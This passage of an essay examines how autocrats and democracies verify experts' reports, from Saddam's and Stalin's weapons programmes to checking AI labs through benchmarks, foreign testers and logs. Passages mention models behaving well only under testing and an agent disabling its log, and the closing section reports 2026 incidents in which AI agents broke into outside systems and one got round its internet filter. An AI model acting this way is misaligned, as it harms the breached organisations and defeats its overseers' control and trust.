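Saddam knew that people lied to him, though. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the 2004 report by the American-led Iraq Survey Group under Charles Duelfer, describes how he used to tour military units and ask pointed questions. He did this much less after about 1998, as his fear of assassination grew. Interrogators asked his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid how Saddam treated people who brought him bad news. Majid replied, "I don't know," and the investigators concluded that he had never seen anyone bring Saddam bad news.

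Saddam's enthusiasm for science made matters worse, because scientists went round the ministry to reach him and often exaggerated the merits of their ideas to win his support. In January 2000 a retired defence scientist persuaded him to back a drone over the objections of Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister for military industry. Huwaysh called the project an expensive failure that produced two prototypes. He may have said this out of a grudge, and most of the investigators' witnesses were prisoners who faced trial and wanted to blame someone else.

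Huwaysh also claimed to have contradicted Saddam's son Qusay late in 2002. When Qusay boasted that Iraq was ten times stronger than in 1991, Huwaysh said it was 100 times weaker. Saddam said nothing, and Huwaysh kept his job. If the story is true, a minister with a record of success could sometimes risk open disagreement.

By then Saddam needed his officials to be open with foreign inspectors and had decided to stop withholding information, but staff in the weapons industry, used to years of orders to deceive, didn't believe the policy had changed. So his vice-president had to address them for three hours in early 2003. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Braut-Hegghammer attributes part of Iraq's muddled response to inspections to problems like this between leaders and the people meant to carry out their orders.

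### Stalin's second source

Stalin killed far more people than Saddam did, but he got a working bomb and broadly accurate reports about it. After the Americans destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, he urgently wanted a bomb and put Lavrenty Beria, his police chief, in charge of building one, with the physicist Igor Kurchatov as scientific head.

Beria knew no physics, but a Soviet spy at Los Alamos, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Kurchatov read this material but most of his colleagues did not, so Beria could compare their measurements with the American ones.

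Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Beria thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a team made up its figure for some important quantity, and that a cheat would pick at random from 20 plausible values. If the team's figure matches the stolen American one, the chance that it cheated falls to about 2 per cent. This assumes that the team hasn't seen the stolen figure and that an honest team would have measured correctly. The comparison also tested the stolen intelligence, since Beria suspected that the Americans might be feeding his spies false information.

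Stalin mostly heard the truth. The physicists had a better design of their own, but they expected terrible punishment for a failure, so they first built a close copy of the American bomb, which everyone knew worked. According to a story that circulated among them, Beria later gave the highest honours to those he would have shot if the test had failed, and the next highest to those he would have imprisoned.

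In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway describes a group of suspicious officials who visited the plant before the test. They asked the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov how he knew that the metal he was working on was plutonium, not iron. He held it to a radiation counter, which crackled. Someone suggested it might be iron with a little plutonium rubbed on the outside. He told them to feel how warm it was, and one of them objected that anyone could heat a piece of iron. Before going to bed, Aleksandrov invited them to sit and watch until morning to see whether it cooled.

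These visitors understood much less physics than Aleksandrov, but they considered what a cheat would have done and asked for something a cheat couldn't produce. Saddam's officials could have made a similar check by asking to see the uranium weighed.

The bomb exploded on 29 August 1949 at a site in Kazakhstan. Even then, by Holloway's account, Beria telephoned a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether this one had looked the same, and whether Kurchatov was fooling them. When Beria rang Stalin, Stalin replied that he already knew, so someone else was evidently reporting to him from the site. Within days an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and on 23 September President Truman announced it, so Stalin's main enemy had confirmed his scientists' claim.

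The bomb test showed Stalin that the weapon worked, but it gave him no information about the programme's radioactive waste. From 1949 the same frightened, closely watched organisation that built the bomb on time dumped waste from its plutonium plant into the Techa, a river on which more than 20,000 villagers depended. A survey in 1951 found serious contamination. Whatever Stalin heard about it, no comparable event forced him to confront it.

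### The crown prince's rate of return

Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, started Neom in 2017 as a new city in the desert. He wanted buildings that seemed to defy gravity and an economy that didn't depend on oil. Its centrepiece, the Line, was to be a pair of skyscrapers 106 miles long, and Neom as a whole was to hold nine million people by 2045. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong at Saudi Arabia’s Futuristic Metropolis in the Desert* described an internal audit of more than 100 pages, marked "final draft", which the paper's reporters had read.

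The prince had encouraged managers to use the internal rate of return, a standard measure that is roughly the yearly profit on an investment as a percentage of its cost. In a simplified example, a resort that costs 100 and earns 9 a year returns 9 per cent. If the cost rises to 130, the return falls to about 7 per cent. Managers can restore it by cutting 30 from the cost, or by assuming guests will bring in 11.7 a year.

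A 2023 review of Trojena, a planned ski resort, found that costs had risen by over $10 billion and that the projected return had fallen to 7 per cent, below the target of about 9. Planners then raised the assumed price of a night at a luxury campsite from $216 to $704, and of a room at a hiking hotel from $489 to $1,866. Changes like these raised the projected return to 9.3 per cent. The resort had no guests yet, so nobody could show that the new prices were wrong.

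The auditors found "evidence of deliberate manipulation" by some managers. One executive, Antoni Vives, had written to colleagues before an important meeting that "we must not proactively mention cost at all." The island resort of Sindalah lost a project manager who had challenged its cost estimates. When an adviser refused to validate Sindalah's projections, the consultancy McKinsey validated them instead. According to a former employee, executives refused to let The Line's original architect tell the prince about its high cost.

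McKinsey denied any involvement in manipulating financial reports, and a lawyer for Vives said his work was honest. Neom accused the Journal of misinterpreting the figures. One of them, from a draft board presentation, was an estimate that finishing the city by 2080 would cost $8.8 trillion, more than 25 times the annual Saudi budget.

Visitors could see some of the truth for themselves. Sindalah opened with a party in October 2024, over three years late, at about three times its original budget and with unfinished hotels. The prince didn't attend, and weeks later Neom's chief executive of six years had left. The auditors had presented their findings to members of the board that spring. The prince chairs that board, but it is unclear what he read and when.

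The prince does not seem to have been simply misled, since he rejected unwelcome advice at least once. Staff had repeatedly urged cutting the Line's height from 1,640 feet to about 1,000 to save money. Board minutes from the spring of 2024 record that he "clarified the inappropriateness of reducing the height" and told them to save elsewhere. After that, a manager who wanted to keep his job could change little except assumptions such as the price of a tent.

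The main difference from Iraq is that Neom's managers had heard what the prince would not accept. Saddam's scientists hid a delay without waiting to find out whether he would accept it or punish them. The Journal calls what happened at Neom a "dance of mutual delusion", which seems fair, though the audit was about the managers' conduct and was not meant to judge the prince's.

### Do interfering rulers get slower bombs?

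The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks rulers damage such projects by how they treat the experts. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) and an essay in Foreign Affairs the same year, he pointed out that nuclear weapons had become harder to get even as the knowledge spread. By his count, all seven countries that started a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, three had succeeded, after about 17 years.

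Hymans argues that good scientists care about solving the problem and about the respect of other experts. In states with weak institutions, a ruler is tempted to manage them through favours, threats and sudden changes of plan. The scientists protect themselves by avoiding difficult decisions, fighting over credit and blame, and no longer telling one another about mistakes, so the project slows down even if the ruler gives it unlimited money. Hymans contrasts Iraq with China, where Marshal Nie Rongzhen shielded the weapons scientists from much of the political turmoil around them.

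Stalin's success with the bomb is compatible with Hymans's argument, which is more about scientists' autonomy at work than about kindness. Stalin had let Trofim Lysenko ruin Soviet genetics, but he mostly left the physicists to decide questions of physics. He is said to have told Beria to leave them in peace, since they could always shoot them later. The physicists worked under that threat, but they had enough autonomy to build the bomb.

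Braut-Hegghammer's account is harder to reconcile with Hymans's theory. She finds that nuclear scientists in Iraq and Libya mostly ran their programmes without interference from the ruler, and often didn't know what he wanted. In her view, both rulers had weakened their ministries to keep power, leaving nobody able to plan or review a complex project. In Libya, scientists often didn't turn up for work, and staff left expensive equipment in its boxes for fear that the unstable electricity supply would ruin it. The Iraqi programme began to make progress after Saddam imposed Kamil, a notoriously brutal outsider, on its scientists. Hymans's theory implies that this should have made things worse.

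The slowdown may also have other causes. Countries that began their programmes after 1970 faced export controls, sanctions and sometimes air raids. They were also poorer on average, and might have been slow under any management. With 17 cases, these effects are hard to separate. North Korea, a personalist state where fear is widespread, eventually built a bomb, which suggests that bad management is more likely to delay a determined ruler's programme than to stop it.

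Hymans's theory implies that a ruler who interferes in his programme gives its staff more to hide, while Braut-Hegghammer's implies that leaving them alone lets them hide it. Beria seems to have avoided both problems by leaving the physics to the physicists and checking their results against a source they didn't control, which was possible only because another country had already built the bomb.

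### From bombs to AI models

A ruler with an AI programme depends on experts as Perón did, and a fluent half-hour explanation could impress him as much. He also likes to announce things, and a promise to reach "artificial general intelligence" by some date is about as vague as the Iraqi promise of a breakthrough by 1990, so a lab that makes one can decide later what it meant. If he has insisted on beating the Americans, as the crown prince insisted on his tower, his staff may look for a comparison that shows him ahead.

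He has one advantage over Perón because his officials can test his models next to ones that foreign companies sell or give away. This gives him a second source, as Beria had, and he doesn't need a spy like Fuchs to get it. If someone makes the comparison, it should be hard to keep grossly overstating what his models can do. Claims about secret military systems would still be much harder to check.

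A single explosion in front of witnesses proved in 1949 that the Soviet bomb worked, but no number of clean test runs can prove an AI model safe. The stolen American papers helped Soviet scientists because a plutonium bomb behaves the same way in either country. A foreign lab's safety results are a weaker guide, since a model with different training may have different faults.

The three failed or troubled programmes are also poor guides to danger, because their managers mostly hid delays and costs. Richter's reactor could waste money but couldn't do much harm, because it didn't work. The AI system to worry about is one that works, so its makers can truthfully report success. The closest parallel is the Techa case, where the reported success was real.

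But a safety warning often reaches a ruler as a delay. A researcher who asks for 1,000 more test runs is asking to postpone the launch, just as Jafar's report implied that the bomb would be late. If the runs find nothing, the ruler gets the same model a month later. The Iraqi commissioners spent hours on Jafar's bad news and then kept it to themselves, even though they had a failed trial as evidence, which the researcher may not have.

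## How a ruler can check what he is told about AI

Saddam Hussein knew that his officials lied to him, but he couldn't tell which of their reports were false. A ruler who distrusts his AI labs has the same problem.

Suppose a ruler's labs have built 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. The labs correctly report the 900 safe systems and 20 of the dangerous ones, but they report the other 80 as safe. The ruler therefore receives 980 "safe" reports, of which 80 are false. A system reported as safe has an 8.2 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 10 per cent before the report.

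A ruler who works this out is better informed than one who believes every report, but he still can't tell the 80 false reports from the 900 true ones. His only choices are to release all 980 systems or none. Releasing none gives up 900 safe systems to stop 80 dangerous ones, which makes sense only if a dangerous system does more than about 11 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

Now suppose outsiders test all 1,000 systems, using a test that catches 70 per cent of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. Then 930 systems pass, including 30 dangerous ones, so a system that passes has a 3.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. The labs' reports are still worth reading. If the test works equally well on dangers that labs admit and dangers they hide, only 24 of the 924 systems that pass and that labs report as safe will be dangerous, or 2.6 per cent.

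These results depend heavily on the assumption that the test catches 70 per cent of dangerous systems. If models learn to recognise tests and behave well in them, it might catch only 30 per cent. A system that passed would then still have a 7.2 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the test would be hardly better than taking the lab's word.

Testing every system is also expensive. If inspectors tested one system in five, chosen at random, they would catch about 14 of the 100 dangerous ones. But no lab would know in advance whether inspectors would test its system, and a 14 per cent chance of exposure might be enough to keep it honest. In the earlier example of labs competing for a grant, inflating a claim stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached about 13 per cent. Random tests can't deter a lab that hasn't noticed the danger, though, and the ruler would release four out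 of five of those labs' systems untested.

### Second opinions

Rival labs have the skill to run such tests and a motive to find faults. In the earlier example, they kept quiet because exposing a false claim would have gained each of ten labs 10, but the accuser alone would have suffered retaliation worth 15. A ruler could get them to speak up by paying more than 5 for a proven accusation, provided he also makes the accused lab hand over its model. The reward would also attract false accusations, so he would need someone neutral to check each one. But if two labs inspect each other every year, both gain by overlooking faults.

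He can also ask the science ministry, the security service and the party's inspectors to report separately. Suppose each, like the labs, has an 80 per cent chance of calling a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them would both miss 64 of the 100 dangerous systems, so two "safe" reports would leave a 6.6 per cent chance of danger, and ten would leave 1.2 per cent. But if all ten copied the lab's memo, the chance would still be 8.2 per cent, and the ruler would probably feel much surer than he should.

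It is hard to keep agencies' reports independent while also having the agencies argue openly with each other, as Jost recommends. They can't correct each other without conferring, but if they confer before writing, they may settle on one comfortable version. A ruler could ask each agency to report to him first and then let the others criticize its report. Even this fails if none of them has examined the AI system itself, and a ministry without its own engineers will usually ask the lab instead.

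An academy of sciences has members who can read a log and who need less from the labs because they already have their honours. But the members who know most about large AI models have often built one or taught the people who did. Academicians sat on the panel that certified the Hanxin chip. Perón's panel had only one physicist, but he could do the calculations and the panel spent four days at the laboratory. An academy's reviewers should therefore run the model themselves instead of watching the lab demonstrate it. A small country may struggle to find competent reviewers with no stake in the result.

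### What the air-pollution monitors found

China corrected false air-pollution reports by taking the job of reporting away from local officials. Beijing suspected them of tampering with the data, and in 2014 it began to automate the monitoring.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, measured how automatic monitoring changed reported levels of PM10, airborne particles small enough to breathe in. Cities switched to automatic monitoring on different days. Changing the method of measuring doesn't change the actual pollution, so a sudden jump in the reported figure on the day of the switch shows roughly how far off the old figures were. Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. A city that had reported 100 would now report 135, so its old figure had left out about a quarter of the pollution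 that the new system measured.

The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) attributes the gap between the old and new readings to under-reporting by city officials. New equipment might give higher readings even if the officials had been honest, but an earlier version of the paper by Greenstone and colleagues reports that cities with dirtier air had under-reported more, as one would expect if officials were hiding pollution. Poorer cities had also under-reported more, although they may have had worse equipment.

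The correction mattered to ordinary people as well as planners. Online searches for face masks and air filters, which strongly predict purchases, rose after the change. Greenstone and colleagues infer that the old figures had led people to buy too little protection.

AI safety has no equivalent of the air pollution monitor. A pollution monitor measures one agreed quantity, in the same unit in every city, and needs only a sample of air, which a mayor can't withhold. Testing whether a model will disobey its operators would require an agreed list of what counts as disobedience, the model's weights and logs, and a great deal of computing power, and the lab controls most of these. The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The result would be out of date as soon as the lab changed the model or a ministry gave it more permissions.

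A government could still automate part of this checking by requiring labs to send a live copy of every agent's log to a server that neither the lab nor the model can edit. If the agent in the earlier memo switched off its log, the copy would stop too, and an official would see the gap without waiting for four people to summarise it. But someone would have to read the millions of lines that arrived, and a lab could run its most awkward experiments on a computer that wasn't connected to the server.

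### Xi's complaint about the provinces

A ruler can spot some inflated claims about AI without any technical test. In July 2025, Xi asked whether every province had to develop AI. He was speaking at a conference on urban development in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *Xi addresses Central Urban Work Conference, listing priorities for urban development* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes him on new projects: "it's always the same few things: artificial intelligence, computing power, new-energy vehicles". The *People's Daily* put the remark on its front page.

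At least one ruler of an autocracy, Xi Jinping, has noticed that his officials are too enthusiastic about AI, and he said so where they would all read it. He questioned the number of projects, which anyone can count because provinces announce them, rather than the truth of any lab's claims. The public record doesn't show who drew his attention to the problem.

He may also have been looking at the effect of his own instructions. According to analysts cited by Chinascope, a website that summarises Chinese news, the central government's call had prompted the provinces to invest in this way. A ruler who announces a priority and then receives 30 plans that match it has learned little about what the provinces need. After his rebuke, the provinces may write better plans, or they may just rename the old ones.

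### The three per cent gap

The nearest thing to a pollution monitor for a model's skills is a public benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which anyone can score any model. Training a model on the questions can spoil the comparison, as happened with K2 Think. Even without such training, the result depends on which benchmarks an official picks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. These are some of the scores that CAISI (2026) published for it and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as percentages:

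| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100 | 97 |
| University-run competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 96 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 90 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 46 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 44 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 32 |

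An official who passed on only the top three rows would lead the ruler to think that China had nearly caught up. The bottom three alone would suggest that it was little more than halfway there. Both models score close to 100 on the mathematics tests, so those tests are too easy to show a difference between them.

In October 2026 the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence reported that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* explains that the figure came from one benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the figure and called it the lowest on record.

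In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported very different scores on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, which is 28 per cent lower. The two comparisons used different models, and Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models did worse. The article also gives estimates of how far behind Chinese models are, ranging from three to nine months. A briefing for Xi could include any of these figures without stating anything false.

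### Foreign testers

CAISI fixed its list of nine benchmarks before it saw the results, to avoid choosing tests that would produce a particular answer. DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on two of them, because their questions weren't public. CAISI ran the model itself on cloud chips, using the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions to check that it had set the model up correctly.

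It then combined the results with a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A correct answer to a hard question therefore raises the estimate of a model's ability more than a correct answer to an easy one, which prevents a pile of easy mathematics from hiding a weakness elsewhere. On the scale CAISI uses, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

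CAISI expressed the gap in months by finding an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put its model level with American models that were about two months old. DeepSeek could have reached its figure honestly, by reporting the tests on which its model did well. But a Chinese minister who planned around that figure would have underestimated the American lead by about half a year.

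CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts the sale of American chips to China, so it may want to show that the restrictions are working. Its report does include findings favourable to DeepSeek, such as that the model cost less to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. But outsiders can't check the scores on secret questions, so Xi has some reason to discount them. He could have a Chinese institute write its own questions and keep them secret from the labs, which would cost very little compared with a data centre.

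Other American tests have found Chinese models behind. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* summarises CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, a 2025 test on 19 benchmarks. American models solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. In November 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI (2025) judged the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones.

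For a ruler worried about danger, the most useful foreign test may be the one that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI ran jointly on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the model scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

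In one of its ten attempts, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. The testers concluded that it could attack small, badly defended companies on its own if someone gave it a way in. They also found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, and the overall estimate of the model's hacking ability is less certain than those for other models because it rested on ExploitBench alone. Still, a Chinese leader who heard only that Kimi K3 lagged behind would miss the criticisms of its safety in the same document. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, which would give criminals in China the same ability.

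Foreign tests don't all agree. In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security built practice websites with hidden flaws, so that no model could have trained on them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each model ran inside the firm's own hacking software, and the test didn't include Anthropic's models. The test also measured how often models reported findings outside their assigned target, which is closer to a measure of safety. DeepSeek's model did so in at least 4.5 per cent of cases, compared with less than 2.5 per cent for the others. That difference would matter to a ministry that had given the model limited permissions.

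Foreigners can't test a system that a lab shows only to the army, and people may not believe the results of even good tests. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet many Americans still think China is catching up or even winning. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that people anxious about losing seize on selective evidence and mistake ambitions for achievements. A ruler eager to win could make the same mistake.

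### Protecting people who report faults

All these tests check for faults that someone has thought of. An engineer who sees something nobody expected is often the only person who can report it, so a ruler has to make it safe for her to speak.

The engineer in the earlier example expected to lose 5 by warning her boss and 1.5 by staying silent, so she needed something worth at least 3.5 to change her mind. Suppose the ruler offers a reward if inspectors confirm the fault, and inspectors confirm 70 per cent of real faults. The reward has to be worth more than 5, which is half the harm of the bad year her boss could give her. That is a much smaller change than raising the penalty for silence from 100 to 333.

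Anonymity would protect her more easily, but it works poorly in a small team, because if three people saw the log, the lab head can guess which of them wrote the letter. China's cybersecurity incident rules already give her a public hotline, but that won't stop her boss from demoting her. She also has to trust the ruler's promise, which he is free to break if the fault embarrasses him. She would be more likely to believe him after seeing a colleague report a fault and keep his job. Public corrections by labs may also help, such as the one K2 Think's makers made to their later model's coding score.

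The ruler can unintentionally weaken this protection if, like the engineer's boss, he judges warnings by what happens next. He would do better to ask whether the evidence for them was good at the time, which he can do only if he has kept that evidence.

### Could AI replace the advisers?

A ruler who is tired of flattering reports might be tempted to give the raw data to a machine. The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn dictators' habit of collecting all information in one place from a weakness into a strength.

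Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning in an autocracy tends to reproduce the leader's prejudices. A machine-learning system finds patterns in data to do well at a goal somebody sets. In an autocracy, they argue, the leader's ideology influences that goal, the choice of data and the way officials interpret the results. Biased software is a problem in democracies too, but the people it harms there can protest with some chance of success.

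Xi long presented his campaign against rural poverty as a victory won partly with big data and AI. He later acknowledged that some officials had improved the statistics by moving poor people from rural homes into city apartments. When the resettled people became poor again, he questioned whether uniform numerical targets were right. The software may have worked perfectly, since the apartments were real and the figures for them were accurate.

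In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) admits that the 2022 article's bold claims were only plausible. He points to better evidence from Eddie Yang, a political scientist who studied how well AI censors social media.

For *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, using a model that a Chinese social media company had used. According to the paper's summary, AI censors less accurately as repression increases, and least accurately in political crises. People who fear punishment don't write what they think, so the software has few examples of real dissent to learn from. When they suddenly do write it in a crisis, the software fails to recognise it. The Carnegie Endowment adds that users invent puns and coded phrases to get past the censors.

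Farrell reports that giving the system more Weibo posts hardly helped, because they had the same gaps. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the Chinese government doesn't censor, improved the system's accuracy significantly.

This evidence is about public opinion, not AI labs. An adviser that checked labs would read test logs, and fear of prison doesn't change what a log records. That would make the problem smaller but not remove it, because someone has to teach the system which logs show danger. If it learned from the 980 "safe" reports in the opening example, 80 of its examples of safety would be dangerous systems, and it would tend to approve others like them. More reports from the same labs would not help. The equivalent of the Twitter posts would be test results from foreign labs, or from inspectors who had run the systems themselves.

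A ruler who uses an AI adviser also depends on whoever built it. If a domestic lab built it, he is asking the lab to judge itself or its rivals. If he downloads a foreign model, he is relying on people who may be his enemies, although he can run it on his own computers and ask it only to read logs. A model trained on text in his own language could also reflect the official view. Eddie Yang notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024) that Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia backed by the Chinese government, has over 27 million entries, while the Chinese-language Wikipedia has 1.3 million. ChatGPT praised Mao more when asked in Chinese than in English.

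Even an unbiased adviser must decide how suspicious a log has to be to trigger an alarm. Anastasopoulos and Lian show that rulers face this choice with any system that predicts threats, and they describe China as swinging between a low threshold, which produces many false alarms, and a high one, which misses real dangers. A ruler who has just halted ten harmless AI projects will probably ask for fewer alarms. The official who adjusts the threshold will probably try to avoid whichever mistake the ruler complained about last.

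## Whether laboratories in democracies behave differently

Elected leaders can also seldom test AI models themselves, and they learn about the technology from people with something to sell. If American companies hide failures as readily as frightened lab staff in an autocracy might, a ruler's power to end careers and imprison people explains less about why labs in autocracies hide failures than it seems to.

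Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, thinks the political system makes a large difference. In *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI*, a 2024 panel discussion at the Aspen Security Forum, she asked her audience to imagine that Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union had won the nuclear race. She said that if AI goes wrong in a democracy, there will be investigative reporters, congressional hearings and whistleblowers, but "I can guarantee you that won't happen in Beijing." In February 2025, in Fox News' *America must win AI race against 'great competitor' China, Condoleezza Rice warns*, she predicted that China would hide AI failures and lie about them, as it had with Covid. Drexel and Kelley make much the same argument about "disaster amnesia".

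Rice's argument depends on outsiders who gain from finding a failure, such as a reporter who gets a story or a senator who gets attention. In the formula for when an inflated claim is worth making, these people raise the chance of exposure. The argument doesn't depend on American engineers being more honest than Chinese ones.

Rice also concludes that the United States should "run fast, run hard" and avoid regulation that slows it down. That is harder to accept, because reporters and hearings mostly expose a failure after it has happened, and exposure helps only if somebody then has the time and legal power to act. A person could agree with everything she says about Beijing and still want American labs to slow down.

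### Investors, elections and rivals

Others think Western labs have the same motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames a few lightly regulated companies racing "to win market share and attract investor cash". At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A founder raising money is in much the same position as a lab head applying to a ministry, because investors can't read the test logs either. If his company sells shares to the public, investors can sue him for false statements, a risk the lab head doesn't face. But they sue over lost money, so an agent that disobeys its instructions without costing anyone money may never come up in court.

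Elections can also make leaders reluctant to hear bad news. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Donald Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". An official working for a president with that view has some reason to report benchmark victories before safety problems.

In a September 2026 blog post, translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu described the pressure of competition between AI companies. He expects AI to program as well as he does within a year. But he wrote that if he delayed his lab's work, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." An engineer in San Francisco could have written the same thing, but would not have needed to break off a remark about communism, as Liu did, for fear that censors would block the post.

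### Challenger and a bear

On 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger took off, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised NASA to wait. They feared that the rubber rings in the boosters' joints would not seal properly in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, the company's managers withdrew the advice, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

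In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to how engineers and managers had treated earlier damage to the shuttle's O-rings. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged rings, they judged the damage acceptable, partly because the shuttle had survived, and then used that judgement as the standard for the next flight. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

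The same thing could happen in an AI lab without a tyrant or a liar. Suppose a lab's agent acts outside its instructions in 1 per cent of test runs, and no harm follows when the lab releases it. The next version does so in 3 per cent, which seems a small rise from a rate that proved safe. After five such rises the rate is 11 per cent. Nobody approved a jump from 1 to 11 per cent, and staff truthfully told the lab head each time that the new version was only slightly worse than the last.

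*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, examined how well the American military had handled nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, raised the alarm when he saw a figure, which turned out to be a bear, climbing the fence. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for take-off instead of the intruder alarm. Pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan found that fear of blame, poor reporting and secrecy had limited what the military learned from its near misses.

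Vaughan and Sagan show that organisations in democracies can also miss their own warnings. They don't show that regime type is irrelevant, because neither compared similar organisations in a democracy and a dictatorship. Three months after Challenger, the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and the Soviet government admitted it only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. By then an American presidential commission had already held televised hearings on the shuttle, and it published its report that June. But this openness didn't end NASA's habit of accepting warning signs as normal. It lost a second shuttle in 2003, after managers had grown used to pieces of foam striking the craft during launch.

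### Who found the incidents of 2026

In 2024, when there were few AI failures to expose, Rice named the people who would expose one. In 2026, American companies disclosed several cases of AI agents breaking into other people's computers.

The best known is the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it on 16 July, but it was OpenAI that worked out who was responsible. OpenAI's technical report says that the company concluded on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably done it.

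OpenAI then reviewed its other test runs and found that on 18 June an unreleased model had got into non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The model was searching for answers during an evaluation, and OpenAI says it saw no personal health records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), this breach might never have come to light without the Hugging Face attack.

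Documents put before Australia's parliament show how long OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had logged it by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public about two weeks later.

Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to a 2026 report by Anadolu Agency. Hugging Face had made its announcement two weeks earlier, so it probably prompted Anthropic's. By September OpenAI was reporting faster. On 20 September one of its agents got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's account within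 about a week.

| Incident | Who first told the public | Time since it happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, without naming OpenAI's agents as the cause | 3 to 5 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | Anthropic | Up to 3 months or more |
| OpenAI model enters Medicare statistics | Australia's prime minister | About 14 weeks |
| OpenAI agent gets round its internet filter | OpenAI | About a week or less |

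A victim, a foreign government and the companies themselves seem to have revealed these before any reporter or whistleblower did. Reporters then made it harder for the companies to move on. One of the hearings that Rice predicted did take place, though in Sydney. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry there. He said that the company was checking its tests back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

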